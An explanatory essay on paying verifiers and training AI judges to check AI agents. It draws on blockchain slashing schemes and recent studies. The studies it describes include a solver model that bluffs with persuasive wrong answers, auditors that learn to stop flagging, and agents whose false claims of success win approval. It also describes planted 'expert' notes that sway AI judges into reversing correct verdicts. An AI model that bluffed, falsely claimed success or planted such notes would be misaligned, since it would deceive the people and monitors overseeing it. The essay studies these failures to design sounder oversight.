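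The second part of the defence is an assumption that verifiers holding at least two thirds of the deposited money behave honestly. If the same proportion of the committee is honest, an honest operator gets the 20 votes it needs. As a last resort, depositors could agree to move to a new version of the ledger that penalizes the colluding verifiers. They might do this after a huge theft but are unlikely to do it over $10,000.

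The assumption leaves no margin for error. If 10 of the 30 verifiers are dishonest and one honest verifier goes offline, the operator loses its deposit. Drawing a small committee adds to the risk, because if 30% of a large pool of equal verifiers were dishonest, a random committee of 30 would include at least 11 dishonest members about 27% of the time. The paper says that the committee represents a supermajority of the deposited money, which would make such draws rarer, but it also says elsewhere that a small committee is enough.

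The pay scheme also weakens its own assumption that most verifiers will ignore the money, because it pays them for one verdict and not the other. If an enclave signed the vote itself, its owner couldn't report a false mismatch. The paper requires an enclave for the rerun but doesn't say that the enclave signs the vote. Even if the enclave did sign it, the owner could switch the enclave off, and the missing vote would count against the operator.

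### When verifiers judge whether the work was good

Many tasks people give agents don't produce repeatable answers. An agent that searches the web on Monday may find different pages on Tuesday, so a rerun would need a record of everything the first search returned. Alves and colleagues leave such records for future work.

EigenCloud's *EigenVerify Overview* describes plans to extend the dispute service beyond reruns to questions that people settle by shared rules, and to complex or ambiguous cases that an AI helps decide. *EIGEN*, a paper about the token behind the service, calls a task "intersubjectively verifiable" if any two reasonable, observant people would agree about whether someone had done it properly. Two such people would probably agree that an agent emailed a contract to the wrong company, but they might well disagree about whether it negotiated the contract competently.

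Disagreement makes the voting rule much more dangerous. Suppose all 30 verifiers are honest, but each has an independent 25% chance of judging acceptable work unacceptable. At least 11 will do so about 11% of the time, and the agent will then lose its deposit. If paying verifiers a share of the deposit nudges that 25% up to 35%, the agent will lose its deposit almost half the time. Assuming that two thirds of the verifiers are honest doesn't prevent this, because it happens even when none of them lie.

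Verifiers also risk less when they misjudge quality, because such mistakes are hard to prove. Suppose a verifier's vote decides the case, and the verifier earns $100 if the agent loses. If either kind of mistake would cost the verifier $1,000, their evidence threshold is 0.45. If the only cost is embarrassment equivalent to losing $200, the threshold is 0.25. An agent whose work has a 30% chance of being unacceptable keeps its deposit in the first case and loses it in the second. When the verifier checks whether bytes match, the chance of fault after a successful match is close to zero, so an honest operator is safe at either threshold.

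Intent is even harder to judge. In *Automated Penalty Institutions on Staked Blockchain Networks*, a survey of how large networks penalize participants, Alston, Bugge and Lehr (2025) warn that penalizing malicious intent would raise the risk of both punishing innocent people and missing guilty ones, partly because attackers hide their motives. They expect a similar problem with AI agents, because it is often hard to tell afterwards whether someone broke a rule or used reasonable discretion. If an agent told to buy parts cheaply pays 20% extra for faster delivery, a verifier who gains from slashing can easily call that a breach.

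Verifiers who choose the size of the penalty have even more room for bias. *Aztec's New Slashing Design* describes a system in which participants vote to take nothing, 1%, 5% or 25% of another participant's deposit. Its safeguards are better than EigenAI's because slashing requires 65 of 128 votes, so a missing vote favors the accused, and because independent security researchers have about three days to block an unfair slash. The proposed launch settings make all three penalties 1%, so voters would not choose the size of the penalty.

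One reader replied that voting to slash was "fundamentally broken", because most of the listed faults are provable and need no vote. Not every complaint about an agent can be proved, but a careful contract can make more of them provable. For example, "spend no more than $600" and "cite only the documents supplied" are much easier to check than "do a good job".

### Shelby pays auditors for reporting success

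Shelby, a data storage network proposed by Aptos Labs and Jump Crypto, has the opposite bias. Its storage providers audit one another by asking for a short cryptographic proof that the audited provider still holds a particular piece of data. An auditor earns a fixed reward for each success it reports and nothing for reporting a failure.

By itself, this would be disastrous. Crystal, Goren and Kominers (2025), in *Rationally Analyzing SHELBY*, prove that the only stable outcome, if each provider follows a fixed strategy, is that nobody stores any data, nobody performs any audits and everybody reports success. (Goren works for Aptos Labs.)

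Shelby prevents this by having the blockchain pick success reports at random and require the auditor to produce the proof it received. An auditor that can't loses money from its deposit. In the paper's rough figures, a success report earns $0.0000005, the chance of a check is one in 5,000, and the penalty is at least $1,000. A false report therefore costs an average of at least 20 cents, or at least 400,000 times what it earns.

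The penalty has to be far larger than the reward because an auditor who never checks the proofs is usually right. Such an auditor gets caught only when the provider's proof was bad and the blockchain also picks that report. With the paper's other figures, the penalty would have to be about five cents if one proof in 100 were bad, and about $500 if only one in a million were.

False reports of failure can do less damage here than in EigenAI. If most of a provider's auditors report failures, the provider earns less for storage and has to prove directly to the blockchain that it holds the data. It loses its deposit only if it fails that test, so auditors can't slash an honest provider by voting.

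An auditor could still help a friend who is a provider by skipping an audit, reporting success, and asking for the missing proof only if the blockchain picked that report. Crystal and colleagues suggest requiring auditors to register a digital fingerprint of the proofs when they file their reports, so that they can't add a proof later.

Shelby's method works because a computer can check any report with certainty and little computation. No comparable check can prove that an agent wrote a good market analysis, so paying verifiers for favorable verdicts on such work would mostly lead them to approve bad work. When checks take a lot of work or are unreliable, paying the same for both verdicts is safer.

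### Where the slashed money goes

Equal pay for verifiers leaves the question of who should receive the deposit. Each possible recipient creates a different incentive.

| Recipient | Main benefit | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (burning) | Almost nobody profits from a false finding | Victims get nothing, and nobody has a paid reason to report faults |
| Victims | They recover their losses | They may exaggerate their losses |
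| Challengers | They look for faults | They may bring weak accusations |
| Verifiers | The guilty pay for the checking | Verifiers find fault too readily |
| The service's treasury | The money can pay for running the service | Managers may prefer harsh verifiers |

If the people who control EigenAI's treasury also influence the slashing fractions, they are in a similar position to the mayor of Monroeville. Even burning the deposit isn't perfectly neutral when it is in the network's own token, because destroying tokens tends to make the rest more valuable. A verifier who owns 1% of the remaining tokens might gain up to $100 when the system burns $10,000 worth.

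EigenLayer, the system that holds EigenAI's deposits, lets each service choose whether to burn slashed deposits or redistribute them. EigenCloud's *Redistribution* warns that redistribution generally creates "an incentive to slash user funds". The money often belongs to people who entrusted it to an operator and did nothing wrong.

*Risks of an in-protocol redistribution design*, a post on EigenLayer's forum, explains that redistribution also attracts thieves. Suppose a service protects $50,000 of customers' money, and its operators have deposited $100,000. If forfeited deposits are burned, an attacker who takes control of the service can steal the $50,000 but can only destroy the deposits. If they are redistributed, the attacker can take all $150,000. Depositors may therefore demand higher returns, which would add to the cost of redistribution.

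EigenLayer has several safeguards. A service has to choose redistribution and name the recipient's address when it sets up a group of operators, and it can't change either afterwards. Slashed money clears only after a seven-day delay, and EigenCloud advises services to add their own delays and veto periods.

These measures give people time to notice a wrongful slash, but they don't remove the incentive for one. The fixed address can belong to a program that forwards the money to someone else, and a delay helps only if someone with the power to stop the payment is watching. EigenLayer doesn't yet allow redistribution of ether, Ethereum's currency, when people deposit it directly, so EigenAI could pay its rewards only out of other kinds of deposit.

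### Ethereum burns most of the penalty

Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, slashes participants who contradict themselves, for example by signing two different blocks for the same position in the ledger. A computer can check the two signatures without judging quality or intent, and a formula sets the penalty. Eth2 Book's *Slashing* reports that nearly every case so far came from someone running the same keys on two machines, which is usually carelessness. Ethereum punishes it anyway so that it doesn't have to judge motives.

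The person who puts the evidence into a block receives a small reward. Under Ethereum's *Electra* rules, the initial penalty and the reward are both 1/4,096 of the offender's balance, up to a maximum balance. For a deposit of 32 ether, each is about 0.008 ether. The offender also has to leave the network and pay further penalties over about 36 days, so people who report themselves still lose money. Eth2 Book put these further penalties at up to 0.083 ether when there were 500,000 participants.

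The initial penalty used to be one ether for the same deposit. *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251* (mike and barnabé, 2023) argued for a fixed or more slowly rising initial penalty, to avoid discouraging people from combining their deposits. The main deterrent is a later penalty that grows when many participants offend at about the same time. It can take an offender's whole deposit if a third of the network's deposits are involved.

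The reporter gets none of that later penalty, and still earns about 0.008 ether if the offender eventually loses all 32. The reward rises with the size of the deposit, but nobody earns more by making the offence look more serious.

Ethereum's software also allows a separate reward for whoever discovers evidence of an offence, but the network doesn't use it. According to Eth2 Book, the person assembling the block could copy the discoverer's report and claim the reward. Volunteers have found offences quickly enough without the reward, and only one of them has to notice each offence.

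Rewards cannot make automatic slashing work in every case. *Too Late to Slash* (Chung and Liu-Zhang, 2026) shows that a large enough group of offenders can block its own punishment, because the participants who would pay the penalties also enforce them.

### Terms for a $10,000 deposit

Suppose a company pays the operator of an AI agent $500 to process its invoices, and the operator posts a deposit of $10,000. The following terms separate the verifiers' pay from the deposit. The amounts are illustrative.

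1. The service sets aside $200 before the case begins and pays each of five verifiers $40 for a vote with written reasons, whichever way they vote. If a verifier misses the deadline, the service replaces them.
2. The service picks the verifiers at random, and four of the five must agree to find fault. The contract lists in advance the faults that forfeit the deposit, so the verifiers don't choose the size of the penalty.
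3. The challenger posts $100. It goes to the operator if the challenge fails. If it succeeds, the challenger gets the $100 back and a reward of $500, which would be no larger for a $1 million deposit.
4. The client receives its proven loss, up to the $9,500 that remains. A separate assessor, who earns $100 whatever the figure, decides how much the client lost.
5. The service burns the rest.
6. Nobody receives money from the deposit for seven days, so that a salaried reviewer can stop a mistaken payment.

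The table shows what each party gains or loses.

| | No fault found | Fault, with a $3,000 loss | Fault, with a $12,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five verifiers, in total | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Challenger | −$100 | $500 | $500 |
| Client's compensation | $0 | $3,000 | $9,500 |
| Burned | $0 | $6,500 | $0 |
| Operator | $100 | −$10,000 | −$10,000 |

Returning the $6,500 to the operator instead of burning it would weaken the deterrent, even though the client lost only $3,000. Suppose the operator can save $300 by secretly using a cheaper model. By the formula Alves and colleagues use, cheating is unprofitable if the chance of a successful challenge is above about 3%. If the operator lost only the $3,500 that goes to the client and the challenger, that chance would have to be above about 8%.

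The terms also make the obvious abuses unprofitable. If verifiers wrongly uphold 5% of baseless challenges, a challenger loses an average of $70 on each baseless challenge it files. Verifiers could file baseless challenges themselves to earn more fees, but they would have to control more than half the pool to recover the $100 deposit. An operator that challenges itself gets back only $500 of its $10,000. An operator might also invent a client with a large loss to use up the deposit before the real client claims, so the service should wait until the challenge period ends and then divide the money in proportion to the proven losses.

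A flat fee still doesn't reward careful work, so the service should plant test cases and deduct money from verifiers who wrongly find fault or miss it. A guilty operator can also keep its deposit by bribing two verifiers, because a finding of fault needs four votes. The service can make bribery harder by keeping verifiers' names secret until they have voted and by letting the client pay for a second panel.

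### Who pays the fees

Flat fees, unlike a share of slashed deposits, need funding even in a year when every operator behaves well. A small charge on every job would cover them. Suppose clients or others challenge 20 of every 1,000 jobs, and four of the challenges succeed. The verifiers would cost $4,000 and the assessors $400, for a total of $4.40 per job, less than 1% of the $500 price. The reviewer's salary would add to this, but one reviewer could serve many operators. EigenAI already plans to reward light audits from its usage fees, so it has a way to collect the money.

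Paying verifiers a share of slashed deposits is no cheaper for the service as a whole than paying a flat fee. If verifiers kept 10% of each slashed $10,000 deposit and a fifth of challenges succeeded, they would earn an average of $200 per challenge, the same as the flat fee. A flat fee makes honest operators and their clients pay for checks that mostly concern other people, but a share also costs them money whenever it leads to a false finding. One additional false finding in every 1,000 jobs would cost operators an average of $10 per job, and they would presumably raise their prices to cover it.

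A charge of $4.40 would be far too high for a request that costs a dollar. But challenges to such requests should be much rarer, because few people will risk $100 over a one-dollar answer. At one challenge per 10,000 requests, the verifiers' fees would add two cents to each request.

When the fee fund runs low, its managers should raise the charge rather than top up the fund from slashed deposits. If they used slashed deposits, each verifier would still earn $40 for either verdict, but the people who choose the verifiers would need them to keep finding operators at fault, much as the New Orleans judges needed fines to pay their staff.

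## Set the training reward of an AI judge or critic

A flat fee stops the owner of an AI judge from earning more by finding fault, but it can't undo habits the judge learned in training. If the training rewarded reports of fault, the judge will be harsh even when its owner earns the same $40 for either verdict.

### Where the comparison with pay holds

A training reward resembles pay in one respect, because verdicts that receive more of it become more frequent, whether or not the model wants anything. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) use "incentivized" only in this sense in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*.

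In the training method they use, a model produces eight answers to the same prompt, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. A judge might read one piece of work eight times and report a fault twice. If reporting a fault earns 1 and a clean verdict earns 0, the average is 0.25, so training pushes the judge towards reporting the fault. If both verdicts earn 1, none scores above average and this case changes nothing, just as a flat fee gives a magistrate no reason to prefer either verdict. If the reward rises with declared severity and all eight verdicts find fault, the verdicts that call it most serious score above average and become more likely.

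When all eight verdicts are clean, they receive the same reward and the case has no effect on training. The reward therefore first affects verdicts on doubtful work, where they vary, much as a share of the penalties first influences a magistrate's close cases. But training adjusts the whole model, so a habit learned on doubtful work may spread to clear cases.

The comparison with human adjudicators is weaker here because they usually mind being wrong, which limits what a small share of the penalty can do. A training reward includes no deduction for mistakes unless its designer adds one. Without that deduction, even a tiny reward for finding fault pushes the judge towards finding fault every time, and only the length of the training and the model's earlier behaviour limit how far it goes.

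### When the vendor earns more from more faults

Money can also influence which judge people use. A company that charges for each fault its judge reports earns more by selling a harsher judge, even if its engineers train every version only for accuracy. The table uses illustrative figures to compare two versions on 1,000 jobs, 20 of them faulty.

| Version | Real faults reported | False reports | Revenue at $2 per report | Revenue at 10 cents per job |
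|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 18 | 10 | $56 | $100 |
| Harsh | 19 | 80 | $198 | $100 |

The harsh version finds one more real fault, but the customer has to dismiss 70 more false reports. A vendor that keeps whichever version brings in more money will sell the harsh one. San Diego gave its red-light camera contractor a similar incentive by paying for each ticket.

A vendor that refunds customers for rejected reports can still gain by reporting doubtful faults. If a report costs one cent to produce and a confirmed fault earns $2, the vendor profits on average from reporting anything with more than a 0.5% chance of being a real fault. To remove this incentive, the vendor would have to lose money on each rejected report or charge by the job. A vendor whose customers are the developers of the agents under review has the opposite incentive, because those customers may prefer a judge that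 passes their work.

### The solver-auditor game

Agarwal and colleagues analyze a game between two AI models, a solver that answers a question and an auditor that decides whether to flag the answer as wrong. A flag triggers a check that establishes whether the answer was wrong. If it was, the auditor earns a catch reward, C. If the answer was sound, the auditor loses a false-alarm cost, F. Each flag also has an audit cost, A, and staying silent earns nothing.

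If the answer has a probability p of being sound, the expected payoff from a flag is (1 − p)C − pF − A. This is positive when

p < (C − A) / (C + F)

This limit is similar to the evidence threshold for a human adjudicator, but it uses the probability that the work is sound instead of the probability of guilt.

| Catch reward | Audit cost | False-alarm cost | The auditor flags work less likely to be sound than |
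|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 49.5% |

If the reward rose with severity, a fault ten times as serious would move the auditor from the first row to the second, where it would flag work that is almost 90% likely to be sound. In the third row, the false-alarm cost also rises tenfold, which brings the limit back to about 50%. This is slightly above the original 45% because the audit cost is now very small compared with the other two amounts.

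These figures assume that the work alone determines how severe a fault is. An auditor that declares the severity itself can choose its own catch reward. If an answer is 80% likely to be sound, the auditor can expect to lose 0.7 by flagging a minor fault but to gain 1.1 by flagging a grave one.

A larger catch reward can also improve the solver's answers. In the game, the solver gains by bluffing, or giving a persuasive wrong answer, but loses reward when an audit exposes the bluff. At the game's only equilibrium, where neither model gains by changing its behavior, the share of sound answers equals the auditor's limit. If more answers were sound, the auditor would do better by flagging less, and the solver could then bluff more. Raising the catch reward from 1 to 10 therefore raises the share of sound answers from 45% to 90%.

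Punishing the solver more heavily doesn't change the share of sound answers at equilibrium, but it does make the auditor flag fewer answers. If a bluff is worth 0.3 to the solver and the penalty for exposure is 1, the auditor flags 30% of answers. If the penalty is 3, it flags 10%. Agarwal and colleagues note that earlier writers on inspection games called this the "paradox of penalties", and warn that the equilibrium is generally unstable and that two models in training may never reach it.

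The solver's answers improve, but 90% of the flagged answers are now sound, up from 45%. In this simple version, the auditor can't tell which answers to a given question are sound. False alarms don't hurt the solver here, because the check clears every sound answer. If each flag instead cost an operator its deposit, nine out of ten slashed operators would have done nothing wrong.

### When the check is unreliable

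For much of the work people give to agents, no check can establish the truth with certainty. A reviewer, either a second AI judge or a debate between models, has to decide whether to uphold a flag, and it can be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues extend the game to this case, in which the auditor's reward depends on the reviewer's decision.

Suppose the reviewer wrongly upholds 20% of flags against sound work. With the values in the first row of the table, an auditor that is certain an answer is sound would lose an average of 0.7 by flagging it. With a catch reward of 10 and a false-alarm cost of 1, it would gain an average of 1.1, so it does best by flagging everything. These two values reward flagging everything whenever the reviewer wrongly upholds more than 10% of flags against sound work. Raising the false-alarm cost to 10 removes that incentive at the 20% error rate, because a flag against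 sound work then loses an average of 6.1.

A reward that rises with severity is more dangerous for tasks such as judging a market analysis than for tasks such as running code, because reviewers make more mistakes on the first kind and each mistake may earn the auditor a large reward.

### What happened when the two models trained together

Agarwal and colleagues also tried the game on programming problems. The solver and the auditor both started as copies of Qwen2.5-Coder, a small model with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The solver wrote a program or declined to answer. The auditor then either wrote a one-line test meant to fail if the program had a bug, or declined. The researchers could run both the program and the test, so they knew whether the auditor had caught a real bug.

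The rewards changed during training. A controller chose among eight sets of rewards, favoring those that had led to better results on a separate group of problems. It gave the lowest score to a wrong program that the auditor missed, and a score slightly above zero to a refusal to answer.

The main measure was solver hallucination, the share of all responses that were wrong programs. It fell from 0.619 to 0.286. Under three other methods, including one that trained the solver alone, it ended between 0.598 and 0.622. The researchers ran each method only once, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

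On 400 new problems, the solver from the main method gave wrong programs 57% of the time, compared with 84% under a simpler, fixed reward. This was partly because it declined far more often, and it also solved fewer problems overall. Many of these refusals were sensible. When forced to answer every problem, it failed on 99% of those it would have declined and 85% of the full set.

A designer trying to avoid an overly harsh judge can easily produce one that rarely flags anything, as happened with one of the comparison methods. Throughout training, the auditor earned 1 for catching a bug, lost 1 for a false alarm and lost 2 for an unusable test. Declining to test a faulty program carried no penalty. As the solver improved, bugs became rarer and flagging programs became less worthwhile. Partway through training, the auditor declined to test 99.7% of the time.

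The experiment doesn't test a reward that rises with severity, because within each set of rewards the auditor got the same reward for catching a trivial bug as for catching a disastrous one. The ratio of the reward for a catch to the penalty for a false alarm varied across the eight sets, from about three to one down to less than one to two, but the controller mixed all eight in a single run, so the results don't separate their effects. The prediction that a reward rising with severity would produce more false alarms is still based on the formula.

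### Critics that list more faults

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) provides some older evidence about rewarding a model for each complaint. It describes CriticGPT, a critic that OpenAI built from a GPT-4 model to find mistakes in code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs and ranked several critiques of each program. OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings and used its predictions as the critic's training reward.

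The training reward didn't include a bonus per complaint, but a later search step did. To produce one critique, the search generated 28 candidates and picked the one with the highest total of predicted ranking score and a bonus for each passage it criticized. Suppose one critique has a ranking score of 2.0 and criticizes three passages, while another scores 1.4 and criticizes six. The first wins by 2.3 to 2.0 if the bonus is 0.1 per passage, but the second wins by 3.2 to 2.9 if the bonus is 0.3. The bonus works like a small conviction fee for each complaint, and the ranking score limits its effect.

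Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to include invented bugs and trivial complaints. The researchers could adjust the bonus to raise or lower both rates together, but they didn't know which balance would be best for training other models. Most of their tests used a setting that produced about four complaints per critique.

Contractors who started from one of CriticGPT's critiques could reject its complaints, and they often deleted some. The edited critiques contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own and were about as thorough, but they still contained more invented bugs than critiques that contractors wrote without help.

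In another test, the critic examined answers that a contractor had already rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of those cases decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, this happened only 6% of the time. The 24% rate makes the critic useful for choosing which answers to review again, but penalizing every answer it complained about would have penalized about three acceptable answers for each seriously flawed one.

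CriticGPT worked on short pieces of code and belongs to an earlier generation of models, so its error rates are a poor guide to current critics. One newer approach makes the critic prove its point. Agarwal and colleagues required their auditor to write a test that failed, and they list several other recent methods that train a test writer alongside a model that writes code. Many of these reward tests that expose faulty code. If the critic invents a bug, its test will usually fail on a correct program too, so a computer can reject the complaint.

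That doesn't help with complaints that nobody can turn into a test. Curl has received both good and bad AI-assisted reports, which suggests that precision depends heavily on who is using the model and why. The 2026 studies of AI judges discussed below measure whole verdicts rather than individual complaints, so they don't show how often a current critic invents a fault.

### Judges that err without a reward for harshness

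An AI judge can be too lenient or too harsh even if nobody rewarded it for either. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 AI judges on 1,019 recorded attempts by agents to carry out tasks on a computer or phone. Three people independently checked each attempt, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The AI judges read the agent's written reasoning and actions and saw its last five screenshots.

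Most of the judges were too lenient. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one across all judges, and by about two to one among the strongest. Part of the imbalance arose because 57% of the attempts had failed, but adjusting for that still leaves a ratio of a little over two to one. GPT-4o, for example, accepted 97% of the successful attempts but caught only 69% of the failed ones. A smaller group of judges was too strict. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, caught 87% of the failed attempts but accepted only 81% of the successful ones.

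The lenient judges seem to have relied too heavily on the agents' own accounts. Removing the agent's written reasoning and actions changed about 23% of verdicts, while varying which screenshots the judges saw changed only 5% to 7%. An agent that ended by claiming success could therefore win approval for a task it hadn't finished.

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, found that a false claim of expert review can also make judges too harsh. Their judges could run code, query databases and inspect files. The researchers added one sentence to the judge's instructions, saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and found that it failed (or, in other cases, that it succeeded). The sentence offered no evidence, yet it overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts.

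In one case, an agent had moved 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, then failed the agent to match the expert's supposed finding. In at least two-thirds of the cases where the note misled the study's two Claude models, they likewise investigated, reached the right conclusion and then reversed it. They were also more likely to change a correct verdict after a longer investigation, while the other two judges were less likely to.

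False notes that said "failed" did more damage than false notes that said "succeeded" on four of the five sets of tasks. The exception was SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of real software problems. Brown and colleagues suspect that the agents' own passing tests made those verdicts harder to overturn, or that the judges had seen some of the problems in training.

The two studies are more consistent than their headlines suggest. Sun and colleagues measured the mistakes judges make without seeing an outside opinion, and Brown and colleagues measured how far an outside opinion moves them. In both, judges gave too much weight to confident statements, which made them too lenient when an agent claimed success and too harsh when a reviewer claimed failure.

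Even a change in how harsh the verdicts are doesn't prove that somebody changed the reward. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared judges on the same answers and found that replacing the judge could change the scores. One of the stronger judges reversed 14.7% of its choices when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. The software that reads the verdicts can also distort them. In one of their experiments, it recorded an unreadable first-round reply as a vote for the first answer. Software that recorded unreadable replies as findings of fault would make a judge look harsher than it is.

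To test whether the reward is the cause, a developer can train copies of the same starting model on the same cases, some with the suspect reward and some without it. Both groups should then decide the same planted test cases, with the same instructions and the same software to read their verdicts. Each group needs several copies because training runs differ by chance.

This evidence also supports giving a judge that starts out lenient some extra reward for catching faults, which can make it more accurate. Sun and colleagues trained their judge for accuracy and then, in a second stage, specifically to avoid accepting failed attempts. The larger version was close to balanced, accepting 85% of the successes and catching 86% of the failures. The designer should set the extra reward by measuring how often the judge accepts failures and how often it rejects successes, and stop raising it once the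 judge no longer favors either verdict.

### Severe harms and sensitive alarms

The main objection to a severity-neutral reward is that severe harms call for more sensitive alarms. A smoke detector that sometimes goes off for burnt toast is annoying, but still better than one that waits until it is 50% sure of a fire. Similarly, an AI judge that watches an agent with access to a company's bank account should flag a problem on much weaker evidence than a judge that checks the agent's spelling.

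This is right for a flag, which sends work to someone for review, but not for a verdict, which imposes a penalty. Suppose a missed fault would cost a company $10,000 and a review costs $50. A review is worthwhile whenever the probability of a fault is above 0.5%. But a verdict that takes a $10,000 deposit from the operator should require a probability above 50%, if wrongly taking the deposit is as bad as wrongly leaving a $10,000 harm unpunished.

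A sensitive alarm might flag 100 of 1,000 jobs and catch nine of the ten that are faulty. Reviewing the flagged jobs would cost $5,000 and prevent $90,000 of harm, so it would be worthwhile even though 91 of the flags are false. But if each flag cost an operator its deposit, operators who did their jobs properly would lose $910,000.

So a designer can reasonably give an auditor a large reward for catches and a small penalty for false alarms when a flag leads only to review. The catch reward can also be larger for more dangerous work, as long as the increase depends on something the auditor doesn't control. For example, the designer knows before a job starts whether the agent can send payments, and can set a higher catch reward for every job where it can.

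The cost of a false alarm should include any losses the flag causes before the review ends. If a flag stops the agent for a day and the delay costs $450, the cost of a false alarm rises from $50 to $500. If a real fault would cost $10,000, a flag should then require about a 5% probability of a fault, ten times the previous threshold.

If the reward for a correct verdict rises with the penalty, the deduction for a false finding should rise too, because a larger penalty does more harm to an innocent operator. The simplest reward gives the judge 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the penalty. Severity needs a separate reward, which falls as the squared difference grows between the judge's figure and a blind rating by someone paid a flat fee.

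### Keep the flag from becoming the verdict

A review protects an innocent operator only if the reviewer is willing to disagree with the flag. The false notes that Brown and colleagues used resemble flags, and they led one judge to reverse 18% of its correct verdicts on average. If a reviewer who would clear 95 of 100 sound jobs without seeing flags reversed verdicts at that rate after seeing them, it would wrongly find fault in about 17 of those 95.

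Brown and colleagues tried several remedies on that judge. The most effective was an instruction not to defer to any earlier verdict, which cut the harmful reversals from 18% to 5%. But false notes had also led the judge to correct 30% of the verdicts it would otherwise have got wrong, and the instruction cut that figure to 12%. A second pass that checked whether each finding of failure cited a specific fault barely helped, since 16% of correct verdicts still changed.

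Hiding the flag from the reviewer is probably safer. When the reviewer needs to know where to look, the flag can contain a question or evidence but no conclusion. In a related test, Brown and colleagues found that asking the judge to check for a type of error influenced it far less than asserting that the error was present. "Check whether all 200 rows arrived" is therefore a better message than "this job failed", and a failing test that the reviewer can run is better still.

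Hiding the flag from the judge is easier if the judge also receives unflagged work. Agarwal and colleagues propose sending a judge every flagged answer and a random sample of the others. The auditor can lose reward for faults found in the sample, so it can't do well by never flagging anything. They don't suggest hiding the flags from the judge, but the sample makes that possible, because the judge can no longer infer that an answer was flagged from the fact that it was sent for review.

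The sample also gives a fair estimate of how much of the work is faulty. Suppose the auditor flags 100 of 1,000 answers and the judge finds 60 of them wrong. The judge also reviews a tenth of the other 900 and finds three wrong. Each of those three stands for ten, so the estimate is 60 + 30 = 90 wrong answers, or 9%. Counting only the reviewed answers would give 63 out of 190, or 33%, which greatly overstates the solver's error rate.

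The reviewer should also make different mistakes from the auditor. Asking the same model again rarely achieves this. When Yang and colleagues took five votes from one small judge on each of a set of difficult comparisons, accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the votes tended to be wrong together. Using different models also helped little in Sun and colleagues' study, where a majority vote of the top three judges beat the best single judge by about one percentage point. For a $10,000 deposit, it may be worth paying for a person to examine the evidence, or for a test whose result doesn't depend on anyone's judgment.
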